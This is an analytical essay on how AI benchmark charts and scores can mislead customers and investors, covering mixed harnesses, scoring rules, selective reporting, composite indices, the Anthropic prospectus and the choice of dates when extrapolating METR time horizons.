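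A chart can mislead when it compares models' scores from different harnesses. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *GPT-6 Astra* complained that OpenAI's launch scorecard did this by setting Astra's 99.9 beside Sol's 7.8. The commenter said a note on the scorecard estimated that Sol would reach about 30 per cent on the newer harness.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's context management |
|---|---|---|
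| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% (estimate) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Astra's score is nearly 13 times Sol's in the mixed comparison, 8 times on the Standard harness, and a little over 3 times on the newer one. Astra leads on both harnesses, and the note discloses the mixing, but readers remember the ratio from the mixed comparison.

Astra clearly leads Claude Opus 5 on the Standard harness. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16 per cent for that model at its High setting, the only one ARC Prize tested on these games, while Astra scored 54.8 per cent at its own High setting. The order is much less certain when the models get more help. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents that lets the model search its past moves and write programs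 to analyse them. The toolkit's makers ran the test themselves to promote their product, apparently on the 25 public games, and Astra had no such tools in ARC Prize's two main tests. The result therefore can't be ranked against Astra's, but it does show that a score near 100 on ARC-AGI-3 no longer proves that a model is better than Opus 5.

Astra's score also depended more on settings with the Standard harness than with the newer one. Across six levels of reasoning effort, its score on the newer harness stayed between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent, so OpenAI gained little by quoting the highest. On the Standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent. "Saturates" is therefore accurate only for the newer harness.

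The two organisations drew different conclusions from the same runs. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declared the AGI era at the launch briefing. ARC Prize called Astra a major milestone but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. However, ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and clear goals, which most work outside a benchmark lacks. ARC Prize is more persuasive here than OpenAI, because it had said before any model came close to a perfect score that such a score would not prove AGI.

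### Refusals and partial credit

A scoring rule can change a ranking even when the models, tasks and harness stay the same, for example when a model refuses to answer some questions for safety reasons. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first on the questions it answered itself. It stayed at or near the top when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, but dropped significantly when testers counted refusals as failures.

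Anthropic used the same kind of stand-in for its Opus 5 launch. It disclosed in a footnote to the launch post that, on one coding benchmark, Opus 4.8 answered whenever safety filters blocked Opus 5 or Fable 5. This choice is reasonable for customers of Anthropic's own apps, where blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 by default. A developer who has not switched on the stand-in gets a refusal, so counting blocked requests as failures is more accurate for that developer.

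Partial credit makes a bigger difference on OSWorld 2.0, the computer-use test that Anthropic also cited. Epoch AI describes it as 108 long tasks in real desktop and web applications, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. According to Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0*, each task has an average of about 27 checkpoints. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints a model passes, while the full-completion score counts only tasks on which it passes every checkpoint.

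Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, ran GPT-5.6 Sol under both rules. Steel.dev lists the results as 62.7 per cent with partial credit and 27.3 per cent for full completion. Sol therefore finished about 30 of the 108 tasks and passed roughly half the checkpoints on the rest. Both scores are correct, but someone who would have to check and repair an unfinished spreadsheet may care only about full completion. A researcher comparing two weak models learns more from the partial-credit score, because it can show improvement on tasks that neither model can finish.

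OpenAI's launch post for Astra gives it a score of 72.6 per cent, against 65.7 for Sol. These scores include credit for partly completed tasks, so comparing the 72.6 with a full-completion score of, for example, 20.6 per cent would not show that Astra is three and a half times as good. In Snorkel's test, switching from full-completion to partial scoring was enough to make Sol's score about 2.3 times as high.

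Astra's lead of about seven points over Sol is a better comparison than its lead over Claude Fable 5, since OpenAI appears to have rerun Sol for it. According to Steel.dev, Sol's 65.7 comes from a subset of tasks that work offline, with a simulated time allowance. OpenAI had reported 62.6 for the same model at Sol's own launch, and the three-point difference is nearly half of Astra's lead. Anthropic reported Claude Fable 5's 66.1 before OpenAI used that subset, so it is a weaker comparison for Astra than it looks, even though it is also a partial score.

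## What investors are shown

Investors see many of the same charts as customers, but they use them to judge sales that an AI company hasn't made yet. Anthropic took in about $4.6 billion in 2025. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that people familiar with its planned listing expect a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. An analyst quoted in KSL's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus sharpens focus on AI valuations* found $2 trillion easier to accept when expressed as 18 to 20 times sales. That implies sales of $100 billion to $111 billion a year, more than 20 times the 2025 figure.

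Past sales alone can't justify such a price, and another analyst in the same article observed that Anthropic's 2025 sales came from technology that was already outdated. A capability curve seems to provide the missing justification, because an investor can imagine that if models keep improving at a known rate, revenue will follow the same curve.

### From a score to a profit

Better benchmark scores lead to higher profit only if they mean that customers can hand over more of their work, customers then spend more, and the extra spending exceeds the cost of earning it. A benchmark chart is evidence only for the first of these conditions, and only as far as the test resembles what customers do.

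Even enthusiastic investors accept that the link between capability and sales is loose. Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) describes the venture capital firm's April 2026 conference, where partner Pat Grady advised founders to exploit the "diffusion gap" between what models can do and what America's largest companies have put to use. The gap is an opportunity for a start-up that can close it, but it also means that capability has run ahead of sales.

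Anthropic's accounts are better evidence that capability brings in money. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, finds that more than 80 per cent of the company's current revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Customers clearly want the newest model, but some of that revenue would have come in anyway, from people who switched from an older Claude without spending more.

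Anthropic's third quarter shows that a company's sales can disappoint even when its model scores well. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as TheZvi, calls the company's growth of 45 per cent over three months disappointing by its own standards. He attributes this partly to customers' dislike of Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and to a strong rival in GPT-6 Astra, though this explanation is his judgement and not a measurement. Opus 5 had narrowly led an independent index of model intelligence, so an investor who had relied on the index would have expected a better quarter.

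Profit depends on costs that no benchmark measures. Mint's figures for the first half of 2026 show revenue of $16.3 billion and almost $9 billion spent on computing and infrastructure, or about 55 cents per dollar of revenue. A year earlier Anthropic had spent about two dollars for every dollar it took in. Its operating loss shrank from $2.1 billion to $693 million, and it made a small operating profit in the second quarter. (The net loss of $80.7 billion mostly reflects an accounting adjustment to its financing agreements.)

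*Anthropic's S-1* (2026), an investment newsletter from Cabot Wealth, reports that Anthropic has committed to spending $895 billion by 2045, with nearly $450 billion due by the end of 2030. That averages a little over $100 billion a year through 2030. Third-quarter revenue was $16.9 billion, or about $68 billion a year. At its recent growth rate, Anthropic could close the gap within a year. If growth stalled, it would still owe the money, even if its benchmark scores kept rising.

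### Sequoia's line to 2037

Sequoia Capital's *2026: This is AGI*, published on 14 January 2026, uses METR's trend in an investment argument. The essay calls the performance of AI agents on long tasks the "one exponential curve to bet on". It extends METR's trend, with a doubling time of about seven months, to predict that agents will reliably handle a day of expert human work by 2028, a year of it by 2034 and a century of it by 2037.

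These dates roughly follow from the essay's starting estimate that agents could "probably work reliably for ~30 minutes" at the time. The table below begins with that estimate and counts a working day as 8 hours, a year as 2,000 and a century as 200,000.

| Doubling time | A day's work | A year's work | A century's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2027 | 2030 | 2032 |
| 7 months | 2028 | 2033 | 2036 |
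| 10 months | 2029 | 2036 | 2041 |

The forecast for a day's work varies by only two years across the table, which makes it fairly useful to a founder planning a product. The forecast for a century's work varies by nine years and requires more than 18 consecutive doublings. METR's January figures for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 are between six and seven doublings apart. METR's longest original task took 30 hours, so the task length at the end of Sequoia's line is more than 6,000 times that of anything METR had tested.

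Sequoia started from 30 minutes, when METR's best estimate at 50 per cent success was more than five hours. That was more careful than many users of the chart have been. But Sequoia assumed that the length of tasks AI can do reliably would grow as fast as the length it can do with 50 per cent success. The two may grow at different rates, and the rough estimates from OpenAI's internal data suggest that they did in 2026.

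The essay also blurs the difference between how long an agent runs and how long its task would take a person. In its main example, an agent runs for 31 minutes to find a job candidate. METR's curve is based on the human time, and a human recruiter might need a day for the same search, so the 31 minutes is not a point on that curve.

Sequoia says openly in its essay, "We are investors," before offering a definition of AGI that it admits is imprecise. It then lists AI products that a business can already "hire", including Harvey for law and OpenEvidence for medicine, both of which Sequoia has funded. The firm therefore gains if founders and other investors believe the forecast. This interest doesn't justify rejecting the forecast, but it is a reason to ask for more evidence than a straight-line extrapolation of someone else's data.

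### BOND's slides

Mary Meeker, whose internet charts Roose compared with METR's, now runs the venture firm BOND. She and three colleagues published *Trends – Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. MediaCat's *AI* puts the report at 340 slides and highlights its finding that ChatGPT reached 365 billion searches a year within about two years. Usage is more closely tied to revenue than a test score is, because it shows that people want the product, though many users pay nothing.

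Benchmarks play a smaller part in the deck. One slide reproduces a Stanford chart of the best MMLU scores from 2019 to 2024, which rise above a line marking human performance at 89.8 per cent. Marcus had used the same exam a year earlier to argue that progress was flattening. He focused on the slope near the top, while BOND's slide highlights the point where scores cross the human line. Neither choice makes the data false, but investors can infer little about revenue from the crossing, because the line is an estimate of how well experts would answer multiple-choice questions, a task few customers pay for.

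BOND's deck did include evidence against a simple growth story. *AI Market Trends in Charts and Graphs*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, highlights a chart in which revenue lags behind computing costs, and MediaCat's headline quotes the deck on a "mounting tension between capabilities and costs". An investor who read both the growth slides and the cost slides would have had a fair picture. The deck's closing line, "it’s gametime for AI, and it’s only getting more intense", is much less balanced (quoted in University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2025).

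### Anthropic's prospectus

To sell shares to the American public, a company must file a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The S-1 contains the prospectus, the document in which the company offers its shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October.

*Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) describes a filing focused on revenue, losses and governance, with few concrete figures about the product. One exception is the filing's claim that Claude Opus 5.5 reduced customers' costs per task by about 40 per cent compared with Opus 5. This is good for customers, but it could raise or lower Anthropic's sales. If customers pay Anthropic 40 per cent less for each task, they must buy two-thirds more tasks for its revenue to stay the same.

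Most of the other capability claims Rijo quotes are descriptions. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, plans, writes and tests software, and NASA engineers used it to plan a drive by the Perseverance rover on Mars. Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, reads files and operates other applications, and customers adopted it faster than they had Claude Code at the same stage. These claims show that Claude can do certain things and that people want it, but not how often it succeeds or how quickly it is improving.

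Cabot Wealth finds the results in customer stories impressive for software, cybersecurity and life sciences, but far from impressive for other parts of the economy. The benchmarks show the same pattern, with the clearest progress on work that a computer can check.

Anthropic presented itself very differently to the public in its June essay, *When AI builds itself*, which focuses on the doubling of task lengths. Both documents discuss the prospect of AI systems improving AI, but the essay presents it mainly as a reason for society to prepare quickly. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, "closing the loop" is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. He also thinks Anthropic plays down the danger in the filing to sound like a normal company.

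Other readers paid more attention to the warnings. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that a draft devoted about 80 of its 261 main pages to risk factors and mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also contrasts the draft's statement that Anthropic needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models with the chief executive's call for the industry to slow down. Mowshowitz largely reconciles the two by explaining that Anthropic will slow down only if its competitors do.

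The filing shows investors an estimate of the market's size instead of a curve. It values the work of the world's knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion in 2025, about a third of the world's economic output. It also cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion by 2031, and adds that the true figure could be greater. Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity* points out that even extraordinary growth looks like a small share of a market this large.

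The $40 trillion is the value of work that people do, not the amount customers would pay for AI to do it. If AI took over a tenth of that work at a tenth of the price, Anthropic and its competitors would together earn $400 billion a year. That would still be a huge business, but it is one per cent of the headline figure.

A benchmark trend would be awkward to include in a prospectus. Anthropic would have to defend its choice of tests and settings, and a rival's new release could make the chart out of date before the shares went on sale. Anthropic can also show investors its revenue, which is closer to what they are buying. An essay on its own website carries less legal risk and reaches many of the same people.

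Investors also lack some of the most relevant evidence, which Anthropic cut from the assessment METR published ten days after the filing. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports co-founder Sam McCandlish's explanation that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. This reason for secrecy is sensible and would apply equally to good and bad news.

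### What accountants found in annual reports

Companies were choosing flattering graphs long before there were AI models to sell. For *The Use and Abuse of Graphs in Annual Reports* (1992), the accounting researchers Vivien Beattie and Michael Jones examined the 1989 reports of 240 large British companies and found graphs in 79 per cent of them. Companies were more likely to graph their main results, such as sales and earnings per share, when those results were good. About 30 per cent of these graphs misrepresented the size of the change by more than 5 per cent, usually in the company's favour. Beattie and Jones later studied 137 large British companies from 1988 to 1992 and found that their use of such graphs rose and fell with their performance.

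To measure distortion, the researchers used a graph discrepancy index:

discrepancy = (a/b − 1) × 100

Here a is the percentage change shown in the graph, and b is the percentage change in the data. An accurate graph scores 0, and a graph that shows twice the actual change scores 100.

Suppose a company's benchmark score rises from 80 to 88, an increase of 10 per cent. On a bar chart whose axis starts at 70, the bars are 10 and 18 units high, so the second is 80 per cent taller. The index, which compares the drawn increase with the real one, is (80/10 − 1) × 100, or 700. OpenAI's GPT-5 chart mistakenly drew the bar for o3, which scored 69.1 per cent, at the height of a 30.8 per cent score. If the GPT-5 bar was to scale, the index for that pair is about 1,600, far above the 5 per cent that Beattie and Jones treated as serious.

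The index works only if zero on the scale means "none", as it does for revenue and the share of tasks solved. It doesn't work for the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose zero is arbitrary, which makes a "10 per cent" rise meaningless. The index also can't detect a missing chart. A company that tested its model on ten benchmarks and graphed only the three that improved could score zero on every graph. Beattie and Jones detected that kind of selection by comparing many companies over good years and bad. Nobody can do the same for AI until companies disclose which tests they ran but didn't publish.

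### What American law requires

SEC rules tell companies to draw the graphs in a prospectus to scale, which addresses part of what the discrepancy index measures. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can also sue if a registration statement misstates an important fact or omits one needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Congress later gave many corporate forecasts some protection from lawsuits but excluded those made in initial public offerings, so a company that extended a benchmark trend to 2030 in its first prospectus would not have that protection.

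The general rule against securities fraud also forbids misleading half-truths outside the prospectus, but an investor must show that the speaker intended to deceive or was reckless. A company preparing to list must also limit its publicity. Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential draft in June with a short notice that the rules allow, and stated that it was not offering any securities.

The SEC forbids registered investment advisers to advertise investment results, or choose the periods they cover, in a way that isn't "fair and balanced". An adviser who showed only a fund's best two years could break this rule. But the rule concerns returns on investments. An essay that extends METR's line to encourage founders shows no returns in its chart and probably isn't an advertisement for an adviser's services.

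None of these rules specifies which benchmarks to chart, what date the chart should start from or how many attempts a model may have. The SEC doesn't check these choices before the shares go on sale either. The cover of Anthropic's filing carries the standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". A selective chart becomes a legal problem only if it misleads investors about something important enough to affect their decision, and a court would usually consider that after they had lost money.

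## Does the choice of benchmarks decide the answer?

American law lets whoever draws a chart choose its benchmarks, and people disagree about how much that choice matters. People who expect rapid progress say it hardly matters, because scores in coding, mathematics, hacking and science have all risen together. Critics reply that researchers write and keep the tests on which models are improving, so a different set of tests could lead to a different conclusion. Each side is right about some conclusions, because changing the tests affects rankings much more than the general direction of scores.

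### How tests enter and leave the charts

Developers decide which benchmark results to publish, and sometimes they also build the benchmark. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia et al., 2026) cites the example of BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark that Anthropic created and then used to report results for Claude Fable 5.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They selected 60 text-only benchmarks from these and from widely cited papers, and measured how well each still separated the five best models. They rated 29 of the 60 as highly saturated. Even among benchmarks less than two years old, the share was 43 per cent, compared with 55 per cent among those more than five years old.

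The figure of 29 depends on how Akhtar and colleagues count questions. They compare the gap between the first and fifth models with the margin of error, but calculate that margin from the square root of the number of questions, so that a few enormous tests don't dominate. A test with 400 questions therefore counts as having 20. If the best model scores 90 per cent and the fifth 86, their index is 0.86 out of 1, which they class as high saturation. Counting all 400 questions would give 0.05, which they class as low. When they used the full question counts for every benchmark, only 18 per cent stayed in the same class, though the order from most to least saturated changed little. Their data are good evidence that some tests are more saturated than others, but weaker evidence that half of them are saturated.

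Companies sometimes keep reporting a test after it has stopped being useful. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) records which of 56 sampled benchmarks appeared in 11 model releases between April 2025 and March 2026. Eight releases still included MMLU, the exam that Marcus charted in 2024, or its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026), by August 2026 the reports on four leading models (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max) no longer included the original MMLU, the mathematics problem set MATH-500 or HumanEval, a test of writing short programs.

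This turnover affects the shape of the curves. A company gains little by reporting a test on which every model scores near zero or near 100, so it has a reason to adopt a test when scores start rising and drop it when they level off. A chart of the tests in current use will therefore tend to show steep lines even if models improve at a constant rate, while a chart that keeps the old tests will show a plateau.

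Agarwal and Jain, who work for an Indian government agency, show how much a reader's impression can depend on which tests they see. The table compares Sarvam-105B, the Indian model with the strongest published results, with the best score reported for any of the four leading models.

| Test | Sarvam-105B | Best of the four leading models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 98.6 | not reported |
| MMLU | 90.6 | not reported |
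| MMLU-Pro | 81.7 | 91.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 78.7 | 94.1 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 49.5 | 91.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 11.2 | 64.7 |

Even if every score is correct, a chart of only the first two rows would suggest that India has caught up, while the last two rows show gaps of more than 40 points. The newer tests are the better guide here because MATH-500 and MMLU are saturated.

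### What a missing score means

A blank in a table like this may mean that the company never ran the test, or that it ran the test and didn't publish the result. Agarwal and Jain treat the two alike because the public record rarely shows which happened, though some explanations for a blank do leave evidence.

When competing companies drop a test at about the same time, and their last scores were high and close together, the most likely reason is saturation. MMLU fits this pattern, since several leading models had already scored above 90 per cent. Saturation doesn't explain why a company would drop a test alone while its rivals are still improving on it.

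Sometimes the test is faulty. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs behind the GPT-5 bar chart, and named two tasks it considered unreliably graded. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) built an AI auditor that flagged the same two tasks without access to OpenAI's explanation. Across 168 benchmarks, it found major faults in about a quarter of the tasks it checked. That share may be too high, because only about 40 to 60 per cent of the auditor's findings clearly matched lists of known faults, though those lists were incomplete. Removing the flagged tasks raised average performance on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9 per cent and changed the order of some models. A line that levels off at 80 per cent may therefore show the limit of the test rather than that of the models.

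A university can reasonably skip a benchmark because it costs too much to run, but a large AI company has much less reason to. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues put the cost of running GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at $26,000 in the model's most efficient setting. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $26,000 worth of AI in about 11 days in October.

When none of these explanations fits, readers can reasonably suspect a poor result, especially if the company had reported the same test for its previous model. Agarwal and Jain found that Claude Opus 5 led the four models on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs, with 79.2 per cent. They found no scores from Anthropic on three other coding tests, where OpenAI's model led with 73.0, 80.5 and 88.8. Those tests still had room for improvement, and Anthropic could afford to run them. But Opus 5's lead on SWE-bench Pro makes a general weakness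 in coding unlikely, and Anthropic may have preferred other tests.

The best way to settle such a case is for an outsider to run the missing test, though the score can depend on the settings used. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite outside researchers who measured one of Google's Gemini models at 65.2 per cent on MMLU, when Google had reported 71.8. An outside score several points below what a company would have claimed therefore doesn't prove that the company was hiding a failure.

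### The chart with a human line

The best-known chart showing many tests in agreement has AI scores on one test after another rising past a line marked "human performance". It goes back to *Dynabench*, a 2021 paper by Douwe Kiela and colleagues, mostly at Facebook's AI laboratory. *Dynabench* plotted scores from six well-known tests on one scale, including tests of handwritten digits, speech, photographs and reading comprehension. Progress on the oldest had taken many years, while models passed the human score on the newest within a year or two.

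To compare tests with different scoring systems, they rescaled each result:

rescaled score = (AI score − human score) / (human score − first AI score)

The first AI result on every test becomes −1 and human performance 0. Our World in Data, a research site that publishes charts for general readers, later used the same approach but started at −100 and added more tests. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, has a similar chart but shows each AI score as a percentage of the human score.

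These scales can give different impressions of the same results. Suppose people score 90 on two tests and the best model scores 80 on both, but the first model tested scored 30 on the first and 70 on the second. On the Dynabench scale, AI has closed five-sixths of the gap on the first test and only half on the second. On Stanford's scale, the best model reaches 89 per cent of human performance on both. The slope of a Dynabench line therefore depends partly on which model researchers happened to test first.

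Survivorship is a bigger problem. A test can appear only if somebody measured human performance on it and researchers used it long enough to produce a line. Akhtar and colleagues leave human scores out of their definition of saturation because these scores are often unavailable or inconsistently measured. Tests that researchers abandoned while models were still failing them are also missing. In the original chart, all six lines had reached roughly human level or passed it. Later versions are better in this respect because they have included tests on which AI was still behind humans.

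The chart is good evidence that models reached human scores on several famous tests, and did so faster on the newer ones. It can't show what share of all tests they passed, because nobody counted the rest. A fairer version would start with a complete list of tests from one date and follow every one, including those the models failed. For their audit, Wang and colleagues assembled something close to such a list by taking every suitable benchmark paper, popular or not, in nine fields from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

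Kiela and colleagues drew the chart to argue that fixed tests stop being useful too quickly, and complained that models with excellent scores still failed on simple examples and in real use. They proposed a platform on which people keep writing new questions designed to make the latest models fail. Many later readers took the chart as evidence that AI had overtaken people at reading or recognising images, which is close to the inference the paper warned against.

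### Putting every test on one scale

Composite indices are the usual remedy for choosing among benchmarks, because a chart-maker who uses all of them has less room to choose. The method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Three of the five researchers work at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which paid for the work. For each model and each benchmark they assume that

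score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses. When C equals D, the model scores 50 per cent. The slope α is high if a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, so that scores rise sharply once models reach that level, and low if the tasks range from easy to very hard.

Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the formula gives scores of 31 per cent for GPT-4 and 79 per cent for GPT-5. A model with a capability of 4 would score 98 per cent, and one with a capability of 5 would score almost the same, so a harder test would be needed to tell those two apart.

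None of the capabilities or difficulties is known in advance, so a computer starts with every C and D at zero and adjusts them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The data consist of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models link them. If an old model and a middling one share an easy benchmark, and the middling one and a new model share a hard benchmark, the computer can place all three on one scale. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1.

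Between 2023 and late 2025, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year on this scale (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

The method corrects for one benchmark being harder than another, and for scores that flatten near the ceiling. It only partly answers Lewis's complaint that a point has no fixed size, because it assumes that difficulty is spread smoothly within each test. It also weights every benchmark equally, whatever its size. Splitting MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions into two separate benchmarks would make the exam count almost twice, without adding any new information about the models.

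### Dropping benchmarks at random

To see whether the result depended on a few benchmarks, Ho and colleagues dropped some at random, fitted everything again, and repeated this 100 times. The median rate was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as before, and 95 per cent of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64.

They also fitted a formula that converts capability into METR's time horizon, and it translates 0.55 units a year into a doubling time of about four months. The range from the random selections is three and a half months to a little over five, which excludes the older METR figure of seven months. For this period, choosing different tests from the same collection would not have turned the campaigners' fast trend into the slower one.

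This is the best evidence for the view that many tests lead to the same conclusion, but it has two weaknesses. Ho and colleagues don't state what fraction of the benchmarks they dropped, and if they removed only a few each time, the remaining sets would overlap so much that their results could hardly differ. More importantly, random dropping can't add tests that were never in the collection, so every random selection shares the collection's bias. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards subjects such as mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks cover little of the work people are paid for.

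### Did companies train for the tests they report?

If companies train models to pass particular tests, or publish only their good results, models should score higher on the tests companies report than on other tests of similar difficulty. Ho and colleagues looked for this gap by comparing nine "optimized-for" benchmarks with ten others, all from 2024 or later. They counted a benchmark as optimized-for if any of eight AI companies had publicly reported a score on it.

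Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to two to three months of progress. To check whether chance could explain this, the researchers repeatedly split the benchmarks at random and measured the gap between the halves. On average, about a fifth of the random splits produced a gap at least as large. They found no statistically significant evidence of optimisation or strategic reporting.

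The finding makes very large distortions unlikely, but moderate ones remain possible. With only 19 benchmarks, chance alone produces sizeable gaps. A rough calculation from the average p-value of 0.22 suggests the data are compatible with a true advantage of about 0.3 units, or more than six months of progress. An advantage of several years would almost certainly have shown up.

The definition of "optimized-for" also makes a real effect harder to find. If one company reports a score on a benchmark, that benchmark counts as optimized-for for every company's models, including those whose makers never paid attention to it. A company may also train for a test without publishing a score. Both misclassifications tend to shrink the measured gap. If companies train on exam-like problems in general, their models may improve equally on both groups of benchmarks, and the comparison will not detect the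 effect.

The result is even weaker as a defence of launch posts, because Epoch's collection includes scores from Epoch's own tests and from other outsiders. If a company leaves a bad score out of its announcement and an outsider supplies it, the collection will be balanced even though the announcement was not.

### One index, two rankings in a week

Combining many tests in an index reduces the chart-maker's freedom, but somebody still has to choose the tests. In October 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, entered the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in fourth place. The following week Artificial Analysis, the private firm that runs the index, replaced version 4 with version 5, and Kimi fell to ninth, although Moonshot had not changed the model (Pearl 2026, *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*).

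Artificial Analysis also reported that closed models' lead over open-weight models, which anyone can download, had widened from 3 points to 12. The 3-point figure counted Kimi as an open-weight model, though Moonshot had not yet released it for download. Readers of the index would have concluded one week that open models had nearly caught up, and the next week that they had not.

About 60 per cent of the new version involves private questions or held-out answers, which make it harder to train a model on the test. One explanation for Kimi's fall is therefore that it had been trained on too much of the old material. The physicist Stephen Hsu offered another, that Chinese laboratories have given little priority to mathematics and science, where American models are ahead. Comparing Kimi's results on public and private questions in the same subject could help show which is right. If it did much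 worse on the private ones, the first explanation would be more likely. If it did equally badly on both in science and well on both in other subjects, Hsu would probably be right.

Artificial Analysis had a good reason for the change that didn't depend on Kimi's score, and version 5 is probably the better test of new problems. But scores from the two versions don't belong on the same trend line, because a jump or fall between versions could come entirely from the new questions. A day after the change, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon and said in the second sentence of the announcement that it ranked first on version 5.

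### Direction, rank and rate

The trend stayed upward under every change of benchmark that Ho and colleagues tried. Even the low end of the results from their random selections shows rapid improvement, and models improved both on tests that companies had reported and on tests they had never reported. Anyone arguing that AI has stopped improving at this sort of task would have to explain why so many separate tests were wrong in the same direction.

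Rankings depend much more on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found the ten best models of late 2025 within about 0.2 units of one another, which is less than five months of progress. Anthropic's Claude models also did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's models showed the opposite pattern. An index with more coding tests will therefore tend to favour Anthropic, and one with more image tests Google.

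GardenBench, a set of about 100 small everyday tasks, gives a more extreme example. Claude Opus 5 identified every country from its outline, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed 81 per cent. On questions about photographs of paint palettes, Sol scored 78 per cent and Opus 5 only 5 per cent. Anthropic's much smaller Haiku 4.5 scored 44 per cent on the palettes, so Opus 5 may have given its answers in a form that the strict marking rejected. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues ran the same tasks every day for two weeks in August 2026, and the top three models often changed places.

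A short list of tests can sometimes reproduce the ranking from a long one. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (Gusev and Zaytsev, 2026) covers older kinds of machine learning as well as language tasks. For models that classify time series, such as heartbeats or sensor readings, five well-chosen datasets gave nearly the same ranking as all 112, with a rank correlation of 0.95. For systems that recommend products, carefully chosen datasets did barely better than random ones. Nobody chooses the tests in a launch post to reproduce the ranking from a broader set, so there is no reason to expect them to do so.

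The rate of progress is more stable than the ranking, as long as the tests come from the same broad pool. Claims that the rate has changed are less reliable. Ho and colleagues built a detector for acceleration, and when they tested it on simulated data with perfectly steady progress, it raised a false alarm 38 per cent of the time on average. On the real data, the speed-up of April 2024 fell just short of their twofold threshold. They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to look for other evidence.

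Their estimate of the rate also depended on the period it covered. When they added the roughly 100 results they had from before 2023, it fell from 0.55 units a year to 0.42, slightly below the bottom of the 95 per cent interval they got by dropping benchmarks (0.43).

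## Does the choice of dates, models and curve decide the answer?

METR's time horizons depend on the period at least as much as that index does. The five METR figures from January 2026 give two very different rates of growth for 2025 alone. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, the horizon rose from 60 minutes to 214 in 164 days. Dividing the days by the number of doublings gives the doubling time:

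164 / log₂(214/60) = 164 / 1.83 ≈ 89 days

Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, it rose from 214 minutes to 320 in 109 days:

109 / log₂(320/214) = 109 / 0.58 ≈ 188 days

Someone could end a chart at GPT-5 and claim seventeenfold growth a year, or start it there and claim that growth had dropped below fourfold. Both figures are calculated correctly, but they depend on GPT-5's horizon, which METR could place only between 117 and 480 minutes. The table shows how the doubling times change if GPT-5's true horizon was about a sixth lower or higher than METR's estimate.

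| GPT-5's horizon | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 | GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | Line fitted to the last four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 minutes | 103 days | 131 days | 124 days |
| 214 minutes (METR's estimate) | 89 days | 188 days | 120 days |
| 250 minutes | 80 days | 306 days | 117 days |

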